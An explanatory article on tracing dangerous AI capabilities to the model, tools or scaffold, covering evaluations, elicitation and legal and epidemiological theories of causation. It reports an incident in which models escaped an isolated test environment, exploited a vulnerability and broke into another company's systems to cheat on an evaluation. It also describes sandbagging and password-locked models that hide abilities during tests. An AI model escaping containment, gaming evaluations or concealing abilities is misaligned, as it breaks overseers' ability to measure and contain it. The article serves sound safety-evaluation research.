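# Attributing AI risk to one component or to the combination of model, tools and scaffolding

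## Models, tools and scaffolds

Attributing AI risk means tracing a dangerous ability of an AI system to the part, or the combination of parts, that makes it possible. The problem arises because companies seldom deploy a neural network by itself. They connect it to search engines, code interpreters and databases, and surround it with software that organises its work. The whole system can do things that the network alone cannot, and a few of these are harmful, such as breaking into other people's computers. When a safety test reveals such an ability, someone has to work out whether it comes from the network, from one of the attached programs, or only from the combination.

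A *model* is the trained network and its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A *tool* is a program or service that the model can call. The *scaffold* is the software around the model that prompts it, runs its tool calls, stores its notes and controls when it stops. An *augmented system* is a model together with its scaffold, tools, data and permissions. A *component* is any part of that system that an engineer can remove or replace without changing the rest. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) classes GPT-5 as a model and ChatGPT as a system that combines several models with a chat interface, content processing and web access.

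These terms are not used consistently. Many engineers call the scaffold a "harness". Others distinguish the two. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right*, for example, defines the scaffold as the system prompt, tool descriptions and output format, and the harness as the loop that calls the model. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) rejects this distinction because the software keeps reassembling the prompt and tool list while it runs, so setup and execution overlap in practice. Bengio and colleagues at one point count the tools themselves as scaffolding. That usage is too broad for attribution, because an evaluator can remove a search engine and leave the loop that called it running.

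Even a "bare model" has a little software around it, because some program has to deliver the question. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) treats a single question and answer as the limiting case of an agent, in which the software may call the model only once and takes no outside action.

### One task, step by step

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes what happens inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, when a user makes a harmless request to add an architecture diagram to a project's README, the file that introduces the project to newcomers.

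The scaffold first builds a prompt. The prompt starts with general instructions, a list of the available tools (including a shell, which runs commands on the user's computer, and a web search), rules on which folders the agent may write to and when it must ask permission, and the name of the current folder. It ends with the user's sentence, which is the smallest part. The scaffold sends all this to the model, which outputs a request for a tool call to run a command that displays the README file.

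The model cannot run the command, so the scaffold runs it, appends the output to the original prompt, and queries the model again. The model's input now includes the contents of the file, and its next output can build on them. This process repeats, including for any commands needed to write the diagram into the file, until the model produces an ordinary message to the user instead of another tool call. The scaffold stops when it receives such a message, which in Bolin's example reports that the diagram is in the file. If the user then complains that the diagram lacks a bike shed, the scaffold appends the complaint to the whole history and starts the loop again.

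The model only outputs text, and the scaffold runs some of that text as commands, so the model never accesses the file directly. The model also keeps nothing between queries except what the scaffold puts back into the prompt. A long task can fill the context window, the maximum amount of text the model can process at once, and Codex then replaces the history with a shorter substitute. How well a system handles a task of several hundred steps therefore depends partly on what this compression preserves, which does not depend on the model's weights.

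The sandbox that Codex describes to the model, which limits file and network access, applies only to Codex's own shell tool. External tools that a user adds have to enforce their own limits. Adding one can expand what the system can do and also open a route that the existing restrictions do not cover.

### Five kinds of enhancement

Developers can improve what a model can do in many ways after its main training. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, call these methods post-training enhancements and sort them into five kinds. Their examples are old for the field, but the categories still apply well enough to be useful.

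- **Tool use.** Toolformer was a language model of under 7 billion parameters that its developers trained further to use a calculator, a search engine, a question-answering system, a translator and a calendar. On benchmarks of factual knowledge, arithmetic and dates it beat GPT-3, which had 175 billion. On translation it showed no significant gain, although it had the translator.
- **Prompting.** In "chain of thought" prompting, the user includes a few examples of problems worked out step by step, and the model's answers then follow the same pattern. This needs no further training.
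- **Scaffolding.** Voyager, an agent that plays the video game Minecraft, writes code for each action it masters, saves the code to a library, and builds complicated actions out of the simpler ones it has stored.
- **Solution selection.** A model produces 100 candidate answers to a mathematics problem and a second model, trained to recognise correct solutions, picks the one to submit. A 6-billion-parameter model with this help outscored a 175-billion-parameter model without it.
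- **Data generation.** A model writes programming puzzles and solutions, an interpreter checks which solutions run correctly, and the developers train the model further on those.

Davidson and colleagues estimated that most of the enhancements they surveyed improved benchmark scores more than a fivefold increase in training computation would have. They often gave no estimate for scaffolds, because a language model without one cannot play Minecraft or run a chemistry experiment, so there is no baseline score for comparison.

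These five kinds of enhancement do not correspond exactly to the components of a system. Data generation changes the weights, so strictly it yields a new model. Toolformer also changed the weights, to make the tools useful. An enhancement can also move from one component to another. Step-by-step reasoning began as a prompting technique, and developers now train it into what Bengio and colleagues call reasoning systems, which produce the intermediate steps without a worked example. A gain that an evaluator would have credited to the prompt in 2022 now comes from the model.

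### What a dangerous-capability evaluation measures

An evaluation gives a system a task and scores the result. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026) separates the transcript, which records everything the agent produced and did, from the outcome, which is the state of the world afterwards. An agent may report that it has booked a flight, and the test is whether the booking exists in the database. Because outputs vary from run to run, evaluators repeat each task several times. Anthropic also points out that anyone who evaluates "an agent" is evaluating the harness and the model together. (The program that hands out the tasks and collects the scores goes by the name "evaluation harness", which is a different thing and a steady source of confusion.)

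A *dangerous capability* is an ability that would enable serious harm if someone, or the system itself, used it for harm. In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, Carter Musheno argues that a capability becomes dangerous when it materially weakens a constraint on a credible path to harm. On this view, an evaluation must name the harmful outcome, the actor who might seek it, what that actor already has, and which obstacle the AI removes.

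His biological examples show why the remaining obstacles matter. In one study, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. But a laboratory trial with 153 participants, using models from mid-2025, found no significant effect on completing the multistage work itself. Both results can be right, because writing a protocol and carrying out laboratory work are different tasks. The trial doesn't show that later models would give no help in the laboratory.

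Developers base major release decisions on these tests. If a model shows a highly dangerous capability, its developer may withhold it, release it with additional safeguards, or offer structured access, in which customers send queries to the developer's servers and never receive the weights. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers released models with additional safeguards in 2025 after they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons.

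Davidson and colleagues treat any measured capability as a lower bound, because somebody may later improve it through one of the five kinds of enhancement, such as a better prompt or tool. They conclude that evaluators should use the best enhancements available, which is part of *elicitation*, the work of getting a model to show the best performance it is capable of. They also conclude that developers should leave a safety buffer, so that protective measures start below the level that would be dangerous. They cite Anthropic's 2023 policy, under which a task counted as passed if the model succeeded in 10% of attempts, and passing half the tasks was enough to reach the threshold.

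### Capability, propensity and safeguards

A *capability* is something a system can do, and the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) includes how competently the system does it. A *propensity* is something the system tends to do. Bengio and colleagues' glossary defines misalignment as a propensity to use capabilities in ways that conflict with human intentions, values or norms. Neither capability nor propensity implies the other. Musheno notes that a perfectly obedient model can help a malicious user, and that a model may break rules in a misguided attempt to be helpful without being able to do much damage.

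A *safeguard* is a measure meant to prevent harm, such as a filter that blocks dangerous requests or a sandbox that cuts off network access. Some safeguards are also propensities, such as a model's trained tendency to refuse certain requests.

Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. Elementary probability splits the first of these into three factors:

P(harm) = P(attempt) × P(no safeguard stops it, given an attempt) × P(success, given an attempt that nothing stops)

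Propensity and users' intentions affect the first factor, safeguards affect the second, and capability affects the third. If any factor is zero, the product is zero, so a high score on a capability test does not by itself establish a high risk. Capability can also raise the severity, and it can weaken the second factor when the system is good at getting around safeguards.

An incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 involved all three factors. According to Musheno, models undergoing an internal cybersecurity evaluation escaped their isolated test environment, exploited a previously unknown vulnerability, and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, to obtain information that helped them cheat on the evaluation. Finding and exploiting the vulnerability required capability, seeking the information this way reflected a propensity, and the test environment, which was the safeguard,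 failed to contain the models.

The incident also required a path to the internet. Researchers call this an *affordance*, a term borrowed from psychology, meaning a resource or opportunity to act that a system's surroundings offer it. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) gives the example of a system that may be capable of corresponding with people by email but cannot use that capability without access to a mail service. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for developers of the most advanced models, lists the capability to use tools and access to tools under separate headings. A search engine therefore affects the risk both through the model's skill in using it and through the model's access to it.

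*Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) argues that nobody has shown that propensity belongs to the model alone. In many tests of propensity, researchers give the bare model a written dilemma and infer from its answer how an agent built on that model would behave. This inference works only if behaviour stays the same when a scaffold changes the model's inputs, outputs, interactions with the environment and internal processing. The paper acknowledges that its evidence against this assumption is preliminary. Still, the burden of proof seems to lie with those who rely on the assumption, and a scaffold may change what a system tends to do as well as what it can do.

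### Two systems with the same symptom

Two hypothetical systems illustrate the difficulty. The first finds people's passwords using a model, a scaffold, a search engine and a lookup service for stolen passwords. The full system succeeds on 80 of 100 test accounts. Without the lookup service it succeeds on 2, and using a stronger model or adding a few tools barely changes that. With the lookup service and a much weaker model it succeeds on 78, and a ten-line script that only queries the service succeeds on 75.

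The second system sends fraudulent letters, each tailored to its recipient, to thousands of people without human help. It has a model that writes well, a search engine that returns public facts about a person, an email account, and a scaffold that works through a list of names. Ordinary offices have all of these. The system needs all four to send tailored letters. Without the email account, for example, nobody would receive the text the model writes. Davidson and colleagues describe a similar agent from 2023 that researched a person on the internet and drafted a personalised phishing email, though with several critical mistakes.

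Suppose an evaluator tests each system whole and then with one tool removed, taking the lookup service from the first and the email account from the second. Both systems go from a high score to almost nothing. Blaming the missing tool would be fair for the passwords but arbitrary for the letters, since removing the search engine or the scaffold would have had the same effect. The evaluator can distinguish the two cases only through further runs with other parts removed or exchanged.

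This difference affects both regulation and testing. A regulator who wants to stop the password system should target the lookup service, and restricting the model would achieve little. For the letters, banning email accounts would be unreasonable, so the regulator has to choose the part that is easiest to control or watch for the combination. An evaluation of the bare model would find nothing alarming in either case, but for the letters that result would be dangerously incomplete, because the model supplies one of the four things the fraud needs.

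It also affects how long a result stays valid. Replacing the model in the password system changes little, but a developer who tested the letter-writing system before it had an email account must test it again once it gets one. The Commission's chapter lists access to additional tools among the changes that can require a developer to update its risk report on a model. But someone other than the developer may make the change. Davidson and colleagues found that the further training an enhancement needs typically costs less than 1% as much as the original training, and many prompts and scaffolds need none, so a great many people can add a missing part after release.

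## Does a scaffold reveal an ability or add one?

Suppose a model fails a hacking test, then passes after an engineer gives it a better scaffold. Either the model already had the ability and the first test missed it, or the scaffold supplied something the model lacked. The difference affects who else can get the same result. Anyone with access to the weights can draw out an ability the model already has, often with few resources, but an ability that came with the scaffold is available only to people who have that scaffold or can build one like it.

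### Absolute, contextual and reachable capabilities

Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues at Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI models, wrote *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* (2023). The paper sorts a system's capabilities by the affordances they depend on. An *absolute capability* is anything the system could do given some hypothetical set of affordances. A *contextual capability* is something it could do right now, with the affordances it has. A *reachable capability* is something it could do with those affordances and any others it could obtain from its present position.

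A system that knows how to browse the web but has no internet connection has an absolute capability to browse but not a contextual one. To illustrate reachable capabilities, they suppose that GPT-4 cannot add two six-digit numbers. With web access, it could find an online calculator and get the sum, so six-digit addition is a reachable capability.

Under this scheme, new affordances never change a system's absolute capabilities, but only make more of them usable. The scheme therefore seems to imply that a scaffold reveals an existing ability if it counts as an affordance, but can add a new one if it counts as part of the system.

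Scaffolds fall on both sides of the distinction between absolute capabilities and affordances. Sharkey and colleagues count scaffolding prompts as part of the system, along with system prompts and databases, and hold that changing a system's prompt changes its absolute capabilities. They also list scaffolding among the affordances. They partly resolve this by saying that scaffolding programs affect affordances while scaffolding prompts shape capabilities. However, programs and prompts usually come together. A browser plugin, for example, adds a program, which leaves the system's absolute capabilities unchanged, and instructions that teach the model to use it, which alter them.

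The same text can either add to a system's absolute capabilities or count as an affordance. In one of their examples, a model with no hacking ability gains some when its system prompt includes the documentation for hacking software. If that documentation is instead on a website that the system can open, it is an affordance, and the absolute capabilities don't change. It would be odd if this distinction depended on where the file is.

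The phrase "any hypothetical set of affordances" is a bigger problem, because it includes programs that do the entire task when called. Given such programs, any model that can send a request is absolutely capable of almost anything. GPT-4, for example, is absolutely capable of six-digit addition because it could call a calculator. The natural fix is to exclude affordances that do the work themselves, but that presupposes the distinction between revealing an ability and adding one, which the scheme was supposed to provide.

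### What it is for a model to have a capability

Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, define the model more narrowly, as only the function that the weights compute. That function takes a list of word fragments and scores every candidate for the next one. They treat prompts, scaffolds and everything else as background conditions, like the lighting in a room where an expert inspects vases. On their account, a model has a capability if, under some set of background conditions, it reliably succeeds when it tries.

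They use a behavioural test for "trying". The output must change when someone alters the part of the question that matters, and stay the same when they alter only the wording. A model that answers "57" to "What is 23 + 34?" is trying to add if its answer changes when 24 replaces 23, but not when "plus" replaces "+". A model prompted to output 57 for every question fails this test, so its correct answer is not evidence that it can add.

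This condition prevents an evaluator from putting the answer in the prompt and crediting the model with finding it. On their account, it also explains why a model trained to refuse harmful requests usually keeps the capability but tries less often. A perfect content filter would likewise hide a capability without removing it from the model.

If the background conditions include a calculator, the final answer is correct, changes when the numbers change, and stays the same when the question is reworded. Taken at face value, the definition then implies that the bare model can do six-digit addition, which is the same overreach found in the Apollo scheme.

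Harding and Sharadin propose one answer, which they call the fixed point perspective. If evaluators hold some piece of scaffolding fixed in every test, it makes sense to treat that piece as part of the model, and a sufficiently complex scaffold creates a new model. On this view, the ability to add belongs to the model and its calculator together. They accept that this boundary is largely a convention. The convention is workable, but it makes a model's capabilities depend on evaluators' habits, and it doesn't tell us what a thief would get by stealing the weights.

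Their method of ruling out rival explanations seems more useful here. The method is to find a change under which two explanations predict different outputs. An evaluator could rig the calculator so that every sum comes out one too high. If the model reports the wrong sum, the calculator did the adding. (A model that can add might still trust the calculator, so this shows only which part did the work on that occasion. Taking the calculator away shows whether the model could have managed alone.)

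### Revealing, adding and the elicitation gap

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) gives a simpler rule. Under this rule, a model *exhibits* a capability if it responds well across a representative set of inputs, and *possesses* it if some reasonable prompt would make it do so. A prompt is reasonable if it doesn't itself provide the capability. For translating French words, a prompt that tells the model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but one that contains a French–English dictionary is not.

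The rule for prompts also applies to anything else an engineer might attach to a model. An addition *reveals* an ability if it gets the model to use what it already has and the task requires nothing more, and *adds* an ability if it supplies knowledge, a procedure or computation that the model lacks. Many scaffolds partly reveal abilities and partly add them.

The *elicitation gap* is the part of a model's ability that an evaluation misses:

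elicitation gap = best score the model can reach with additions that only reveal − score the evaluation obtained

Any elicitation gap an evaluator measures is only a lower bound, because the model may be able to beat the best score found so far. Suppose a model scores 20% with the first prompt, 50% with the best prompt anyone has found, and 80% with a tool that looks up the answers. The elicitation gap is at least 30 points. An evaluator who reports a gap of 60 points has counted the tool's contribution as an ability the model already had. The 80% score is still the right one for judging the danger of the whole system.

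### Abilities hidden on purpose

To check whether elicitation works, researchers need models whose hidden abilities they already know. Greenblatt and colleagues made such models by training them to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. Other researchers could then try to recover the ability without the password. The password reveals the ability without adding to it, because it is a short string with no information about the task.

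Prompting alone had worked poorly, so Greenblatt and colleagues tried further training. On tasks with long answers, such as writing code, a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred demonstrations. Training on one kind of problem also recovered performance on other kinds, even some locked behind a different password. Recovery was worse when the demonstrations were often wrong, which is a concern for any ability that exceeds what human demonstrators can do. They also point out that this kind of training does not estimate what a model would gain from tools or a scaffold.

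Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, the research group FAR.AI and Anthropic turned the idea into a contest in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025). Sandbagging means concealing an ability during a test. A red team prepared five models, two of which underperformed unless a trigger was present. The trigger had to raise the score by at least 10 percentage points on some task and could not contain any hint about how to solve the task. A blue team then had to identify which models were sandbagging.

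Using transcripts, prompts and readings of the models' internal activity, the blue team judged only one of the five models correctly and accused all three innocent ones of sandbagging. Once it could train the models, it judged two correctly. One correct demonstration of the test task restored full performance in every sandbagging model. Demonstrations of other tasks, on which the models had not been underperforming, did not restore it, so the unlocking did not spread between tasks as it had in 2024.

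Some models that weren't sandbagging also improved after a demonstration. A gain shows that the earlier score was too low, but not that anything was concealing the ability. Taylor and colleagues also warn that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than a model that underperforms because of its own goals, and that their sandbagging models all came from one base model.

How can one example restore an ability without teaching it? Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, answer by measuring how much information training has to put into the weights. Their measure is

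EDL = Σᵢ [ℓ(θᵢ₋₁; xᵢ, yᵢ) − L_test(θ*)]

Here ℓ is the number of bits needed to encode the correct answer yᵢ to question xᵢ, using the model's probabilities just before it trains on that example. The higher the probability the model gives the correct answer, the fewer bits are needed. L_test is the average number of bits needed per new example with the finished model. The sum is the generalisable information that the model absorbed during training.

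Suppose a model can already do eight things with a list of numbers but doesn't know which one the user wants. It gives the correct first answer a probability of 1/8, which is a loss of 3 bits. That example shows which one the user wants, so the total loss stays at 3 bits however many examples follow. If the model has to learn an unfamiliar skill, its predictions stay poor over many examples and the total loss keeps growing.

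Donoway and colleagues expect the information a model absorbs per example to fall steadily when training elicits an existing ability, and to rise at first when training teaches a new one. In companion experiments, teaching a model to multiply beforehand cut the information it needed for a related task by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. The measure applies only to training on worked examples, and its value depends on the training algorithm. It can't be applied to a scaffold, because a scaffold doesn't change the model's weights. But it suggests examining how much information about the task a scaffold contains.

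### Three practical tests

*Does the addition carry knowledge of the task?* An evaluator can often tell by reading the addition. An instruction to check one's work, for example, carries almost none. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested "skills", which are manuals, sometimes with scripts, that an agent can consult while it works. It rejected any manual that contained expected outputs or commands from the reference solution, because these would have given the agent the answers. A manual that passes this sensible rule can still add an ability, as the dictionary in the French example does even though it contains no translated exercises.

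Reading what a scaffold adds is a better way to tell whether it reveals an ability or supplies one than looking at the size of the improvement. On one intrusion-detection task, the manuals raised the average pass rate from zero to 81.5%, but a password can produce a similar jump.

*Does it help a much weaker model as much?* If a weak model with the addition does as well as a strong one, the ability probably comes from the addition. In *Grow the Harness, Not the Context*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) started with a scaffold that contained no strategy and had an optimiser model rewrite the scaffold's code after failures on practice tasks. They then ran the finished scaffold with models of 4, 20 and 120 billion parameters. On a set of website tasks, all three succeeded about 45% of the time. With an ordinary tool-calling loop, their success rates ranged from 6.7% for the smallest to 30% for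 the largest. There were 50 test tasks, so each figure is uncertain by about 13 points. The finished code had special routines for shopping, Reddit and map tasks, so it's not surprising that model size stopped mattering. On a set of research questions, the larger models kept their lead.

The test works in only one direction. A weak model may fail to benefit because it can't use what the addition supplies. In SkillsBench, the weakest model gained 4.1 points from the manuals, compared with an average of 16.6, but that doesn't show that the manuals contained no knowledge. In *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (2026), weaker agents gained little from written advice drawn from a stronger agent's work, but did benefit when they also received a library of helper code.

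The same addition to a scaffold can also reveal an ability in one model and add it to another. According to *One Recipe, Many Harnesses* (2026), automatically improved scaffolds produce gains because a capable model has only some of the working habits that a programming language requires, and the scaffold supplies the rest. So a claim that a scaffold adds an ability is incomplete unless it names the model.

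If a model could have produced what the scaffold adds, the knowledge was already in its weights. Li, Liu and colleagues had three agents write their own manuals before attempting the tasks, and all three did worse than with no manual, by 8 to 11.5 points. This doesn't prove that the human-written manuals added something the models lacked, because bad content was only one cause of the drop. The agents also sometimes never opened the manuals they had written, and writing them took effort away from the task. *Skill∞* (2026) reports a 60.7% pass rate on the same benchmark with automatically optimised manuals, against 56.4% with the human-written ones and 42.9% with simple self-written ones. A failed first attempt therefore doesn't show that a machine couldn't have written the manual. But if test scores guide the rewriting, some of the knowledge comes from whoever wrote the tests.

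### Hard cases

A calculator adds the ability to do six-digit addition, since it contains the whole procedure and helps any model that can type in the numbers. But if the task is to plan the budget of a fraud, and the model plans well but makes arithmetic errors, the calculator reveals a planning ability that those errors were hiding. Because the same tool can add one ability and reveal another, an evaluator has to say which ability is in question before asking where it came from.

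A code interpreter comes closer to revealing an ability, because the model has to write the program that does the task. The interpreter adds a way to run it.

Whether a manual in the prompt reveals an ability or adds one depends on what the model already knows. In SkillsBench, manuals helped most in natural science and least in mathematics, and Li, Liu and colleagues attribute such differences to how well a model's training covered the procedures. *When Skills Don't Help* (2026) found that on 15 hacking challenges a curated manual raised the pass rate by only 6.6 points, to 84.4%, so the system apparently had most of what those challenges required without it. An evaluator who withheld that manual would have slightly underestimated the system, whereas withholding the manual in the intrusion-detection task would have produced a score of zero.

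*Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026) describes agents that use their own model to diagnose failures and rewrite parts of their scaffold, while the weights stay fixed. A scaffold the model wrote can still add an ability as well as reveal one, because the model can write down things it has just learned. For example, it might learn from a particular server that an account locks after five failed logins and record that in its notes, while a routine for splitting a long job into steps more plausibly came from the weights.

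The evaluator can delete the scaffold and let the model rebuild it without the old feedback. Whatever the model rebuilds counts as its own ability in a safety test, because anyone with the weights can get it by giving the model time. A test that doesn't allow this time leaves part of the elicitation gap open. The finished scaffold may still add a great deal to a weaker model, as the library of helper code did.

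**Many copies of one model.** In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, according to *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, 2026). If they all ran the whole time, that is 880,000 agent-hours, or about a century of continuous work by one agent.

Extra copies of the same weights bring no new knowledge. If each copy works independently and succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of N copies succeeds is

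1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

If each copy of a model has a one in 10,000 chance of success, at least one of 10,000 copies will succeed about 63% of the time. If the chance is one in a billion, that falls to about once in every 100,000 runs of 10,000 copies. Running many copies can therefore reveal an ability that is too rare to show up in an ordinary test, but it does little for a model that has almost no ability. The successful attempt must also be recognised, and if a proof checker does this, it is a tool that contributes to the result separately from the model.

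Without a limit on N, the argument implies that even a model that picks every word fragment at random has the ability to prove theorems. Harding and Sharadin imagine such a model. Enough copies of it, with a perfect checker, would eventually output any proof that exists. They require reliable success partly to exclude such luck, but a large enough swarm would succeed reliably. A claim that a model has an ability therefore needs to specify a budget. A large company could afford to run ten thousand agents for 88 hours, but nobody could afford to run enough copies of the random model.

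Cooperating copies are harder to classify. They can divide the problem, pass results to one another and build on partial proofs that no single copy has read in full. A single copy with good notes might be able to work through the same steps over a century, in which case using many copies mainly saved time. If it would lose track of the proof, the way the work was organised added an ability that the model lacked.

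People may also have supplied the method. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took it up after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, and OpenAI denies having seen that work. If the agents got the method from their instructions, those instructions added part of the ability, but if they found it themselves, the model was able to reach it given those 88 hours.

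## When one part counts as the cause

An engineer who wants to know where a dangerous ability comes from will often take out one part and run the test again. If the danger goes away, that part gets the blame. Written out, the reasoning is:

1. Without the tool, the danger disappears.
2. If removing a part makes the danger disappear, that part is the source of the danger.
3. So the tool is the source of the danger.

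The conclusion follows from the premises, and the engineer has tested premise 1, but premise 2 is weak. The fraudulent letter-writing system described earlier stops working if any one of its four parts (the model, the scaffold, the search engine and the email account) is missing. Premise 2 therefore implies that each part is *the* source, but at most one of them can be.

Weakening premise 2 to "that part is *a* source" removes the contradiction. All four conclusions are then true, but they are no longer a reason to single out the email account. Someone who says the danger comes from the tool rather than the model needs a further premise that removing the tool doesn't test, for example that the tool would be just as dangerous with a much worse model.

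The opposite inference fails too. If the same system has a second search engine that works equally well, removing either engine alone changes nothing, but this doesn't show that web search plays no part in the fraud.

### But-for, INUS and NESS

Premise 2 resembles the *but-for test*, the usual test of causation in law. Under this test, a condition is a cause of an injury if the injury would not have happened without it. As Robertson (2009) describes the procedure, the court imagines that the defendant had behaved just carefully enough not to be negligent, changes nothing else, and asks whether this would probably have prevented the injury.

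In negligence law, the but-for test compares what happened with what would have happened if the defendant had been careful, not if the defendant had been absent. Evaluators must likewise choose between removing a component and replacing it. In the password system described earlier, removing the model stops the system unless another program sends the queries, but replacing it with a much weaker model barely lowers the score. A but-for claim about a component is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the replacement.

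The but-for test also fails when each of several factors could have produced the effect alone. The legal scholars Wright and Puppe (2016), in *Causation*, give the example of two fires that merge and destroy a house, each large enough to have destroyed it alone. If either fire had been absent, the other would still have destroyed the house, so the test counts neither as a cause. A popular fix is to describe the injury in more detail, as "destruction by two fires", which would not have happened without both. Wright and Puppe object that this can make anything a cause. If the description of an injury includes the victim's hat, the hat becomes necessary for the injury.

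The philosopher Mackie (1965), in *Causes and Conditions*, starts from a house fire that experts blame on a short circuit. The short circuit wasn't necessary, because an overturned oil stove could have started a fire as well. It wasn't sufficient either, because a fire also needs something flammable nearby and no working sprinkler overhead. Mackie's answer is that it was an *INUS condition*, an insufficient but necessary part of an unnecessary but sufficient condition. In symbols, A is an INUS condition of a result P if, for some X and Y,

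P occurs if and only if (A and X) or Y

where neither A nor X is sufficient alone. In the example A is the short circuit, X is the flammable material together with the missing sprinkler, and Y covers all the other ways for the house to catch fire.

For Mackie, saying that A *caused* P on a particular occasion usually also implies that A and X were both present and that every sufficient condition that doesn't include A was absent. When two bullets from a firing squad pass through a man's heart at the same moment, neither bullet meets the last requirement. Mackie accepts this result because he thinks our ordinary concept of a cause is unclear about such cases.

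Lawyers still have to decide whether the person who fired each bullet is responsible. Richard Wright's *NESS test*, which he named in *Causation in Tort Law* (1985), drops the requirement that no other sufficient condition be present. A condition is a cause if it was a *necessary element of a sufficient set* of conditions that actually existed. Each of the two fires is a cause because, together with the house, the oxygen and the wind, it was sufficient without the other fire. The test also counts each of three votes as a cause when a motion needed only two. No single vote was necessary or sufficient for the motion to pass, but any two were sufficient, and each vote was necessary to the pairs it belonged to.

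NESS still excludes a fire that arrives after the house has burned down, because any sufficient set containing that fire would need a house that was still standing. The equivalent for an AI system is a second search engine that the scaffold never queried because the first had already returned the answer. Removing the engines one at a time gives the same scores whether the system used one of them or both, but the transcript shows which engines it queried.

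*Causation and the Law* (Fumerton and Kress, 2001) discusses the worry that this part of the test may require us to know what caused what before we can decide that one set ran to completion and another did not. This is less serious for software than for fires, because a log usually records which calls ran and what they returned.

### When the shares exceed 100%

Epidemiologists use a similar idea for whole populations. Rothman's *Causes* (1976) aimed to connect philosophers' notions of cause with the quantities that epidemiologists measure. In his model, a *sufficient cause* is a minimal set of *component causes* that together produce a disease. It is usually drawn as a pie with one slice for each component. Each slice is necessary for its own pie, and one component may appear in several pies (Rothman and Greenland, 2005, *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*).

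Because the model applies to populations, it can be used to calculate what share of cases would disappear if one component were removed. Pearce and Greenland (2022), in *On the evolution of concepts*, describe a hypothetical group of 1,000 people in which smoking and another exposure jointly cause 21 of 35 cases. If smoking causes 9 more cases without the other exposure, the other exposure causes 4 without smoking, and 1 case involves neither, then removing smoking would prevent 30 of the 35 cases (86%) and removing the other exposure would prevent 25 (71%). These shares add up to 157% because both include the 21 joint cases.

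The arithmetic is correct, since each percentage describes the effect of removing one exposure. The mistake would be to treat the percentages as parts of a single whole. Krieger (2017) criticises an influential American website for doing this in a model that attributes 40% of health to social and economic factors, 30% to behaviour, 20% to clinical care and 10% to the physical environment. A report that attributed 60% of a hacking ability to the model and 40% to the scaffold would need to show that their contributions didn't overlap in this way.

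### Can interacting causes have shares?

The geneticist Richard Lewontin thought it was confused to ask how much each of several interacting causes contributed to a result. In *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (Lewontin, 2006; first published in 1974), he compares two ways of building a wall. If two men lay bricks, we can measure their contributions by counting the bricks each laid. If one man mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, it would be absurd to compare the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks. In the same way, nobody can say how many inches of a man's height come from his genes and how many from his environment.

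Geneticists had an established way around this. They divided the variation in height across a population, rather than one person's height, and asked how much of that variation was associated with differences in genes and how much with differences in environment. Lewontin's objection is that the answer describes only the population studied, because it depends on which genes and environments are common there.

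A table of invented success rates for a hacking test shows the problem:

| | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Weak model | 0% | 10% |
| Strong model | 10% | 80% |

Suppose every customer has the tool and half have the strong model. All the variation in success between customers then comes from the model. If instead every customer has the strong model and half have the tool, all the variation comes from the tool. The model's share drops from 100% to zero, although both components work the same way in each case.

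Lewontin points out that removing a source of variation can even increase the total variation. If customers are spread evenly over the four cells of the table, the variance of their success rates is 1,025 (in squared percentage points). If everyone then gets the tool, only the models differ, and the variance rises to 1,225.

Lewontin allows one exception, for causes whose effects add. If the tool raised every model's score by the same number of points, its effect would not depend on who had which model, and a result from one population would hold in others. He warns against assuming that effects add, because a study over a narrow range of conditions can easily miss an interaction that appears over a wider one.

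Elliott Sober's *Apportioning Causal Responsibility* (1988) separates two questions that this exception tends to treat as one: how much each cause contributed to an effect, and which cause made more difference. Both have answers when gravity and an electrical force act on a particle, because a physicist can work out what each force does without knowing the other and then add the results. But even if fertiliser adds ten centimetres to the height of every variety of a plant, it doesn't follow that the remaining centimetres came from the genes, because genes without soil, water and light produce no plant. Adding effects justifies dividing a *difference* in height between causes, but isn't enough to justify dividing the whole height.

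Sober's point matters for AI systems because even a bare model has some software around it. If adding a search engine raises a system's score from 50% to 70%, the search engine made a difference of 20 points. The other 50 points are the combined score of everything else, including the prompt and the scaffold, so they can't be attributed to the model alone.

Some statements about shares can still be meaningful. The philosopher Northcott, in *Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance*, accepts that a single organism's trait can't meaningfully be divided between genes and environment, but holds that one of them may still account for more of the variation in a population. He objects to using analysis of variance to measure this. Oftedal (2005), in *Heritability and Genetic Causation*, argues that Lewontin and Neven Sesardic, a defender of heritability estimates, disagree partly because they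 have different concepts of genetic causation and different purposes.

So a share can be meaningful if it comes with a baseline and a population. In the table above, adding the tool to the strong model raises success by 70 points, which is the right number for a company that already offers that model and is deciding whether to add the tool. For a company that starts with the weak model and no tool, switching models or adding the tool would each raise success by 10 points, but doing both would raise it by 80, so 60 points come only from the combination. Any method of dividing those 60 points, including the Shapley value, needs a rule that isn't in the table.

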